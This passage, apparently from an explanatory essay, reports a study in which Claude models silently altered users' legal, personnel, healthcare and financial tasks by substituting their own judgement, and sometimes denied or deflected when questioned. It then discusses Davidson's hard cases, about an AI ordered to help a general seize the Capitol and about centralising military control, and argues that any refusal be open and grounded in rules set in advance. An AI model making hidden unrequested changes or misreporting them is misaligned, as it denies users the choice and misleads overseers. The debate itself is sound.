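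The two Claude models most often altered legal, personnel, healthcare and financial tasks, where a cautious change might sometimes protect someone. The rates don't show how many of the changes were improvements, but a user who doesn't know about a change can't accept or reject it. AlShikh questioned the model about 65 of Claude's changes over several turns. In 75.4 per cent of these conversations it admitted substituting its own judgement, and in 20.0 per cent it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. Admissions that come only after questioning are little help to users who haven't noticed anything wrong.

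### When obedience is the greater danger

An agent that always followed the highest-ranked source would also carry out that source's worst orders. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines a general who commands an army of autonomous vehicles and drones through an AI system. He tells the system that foreign agents have compromised the government and orders it to seize the Capitol and the White House. A general who needs human soldiers has to consider that they might refuse such an order, but that check on him disappears if the machines simply obey.

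Ranking the law above the general's orders would help, but someone has to decide what the law requires. In Davidson's next case, the general produces a memo declaring the deployment lawful. It comes through verified channels from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The AI finds the memo's reasoning unsound but doesn't know that the head of the office is an associate of the general. The AI may be helping with a coup if it obeys, but refusing would put its own legal judgement above that of the office entitled to decide.

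These cases are a strong argument against unconditional obedience, but they don't support letting an agent learn from its score when to disobey. An agent can refuse openly, on grounds its designers wrote down in advance, and leave people free to challenge the refusal. Disobedience caused by a negative weight has none of these features. In the memo case, an open refusal would give a court or Congress time to examine the order, while troops in the Capitol might be impossible to remove.

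Refusal is harder to defend when the order is lawful and the danger lies in its long-term effects. Davidson describes a future military in which machines carry out every order, but thousands of officers each control only a part of the force. An AI system receives a lawful instruction to connect everything to a single terminal. Whoever held that terminal, including a thief, could then direct the whole military without the safeguard of needing many people's cooperation. But if every unit that could do the work is automated, refusing effectively gives the AI a veto over how a government organises its own armed forces.
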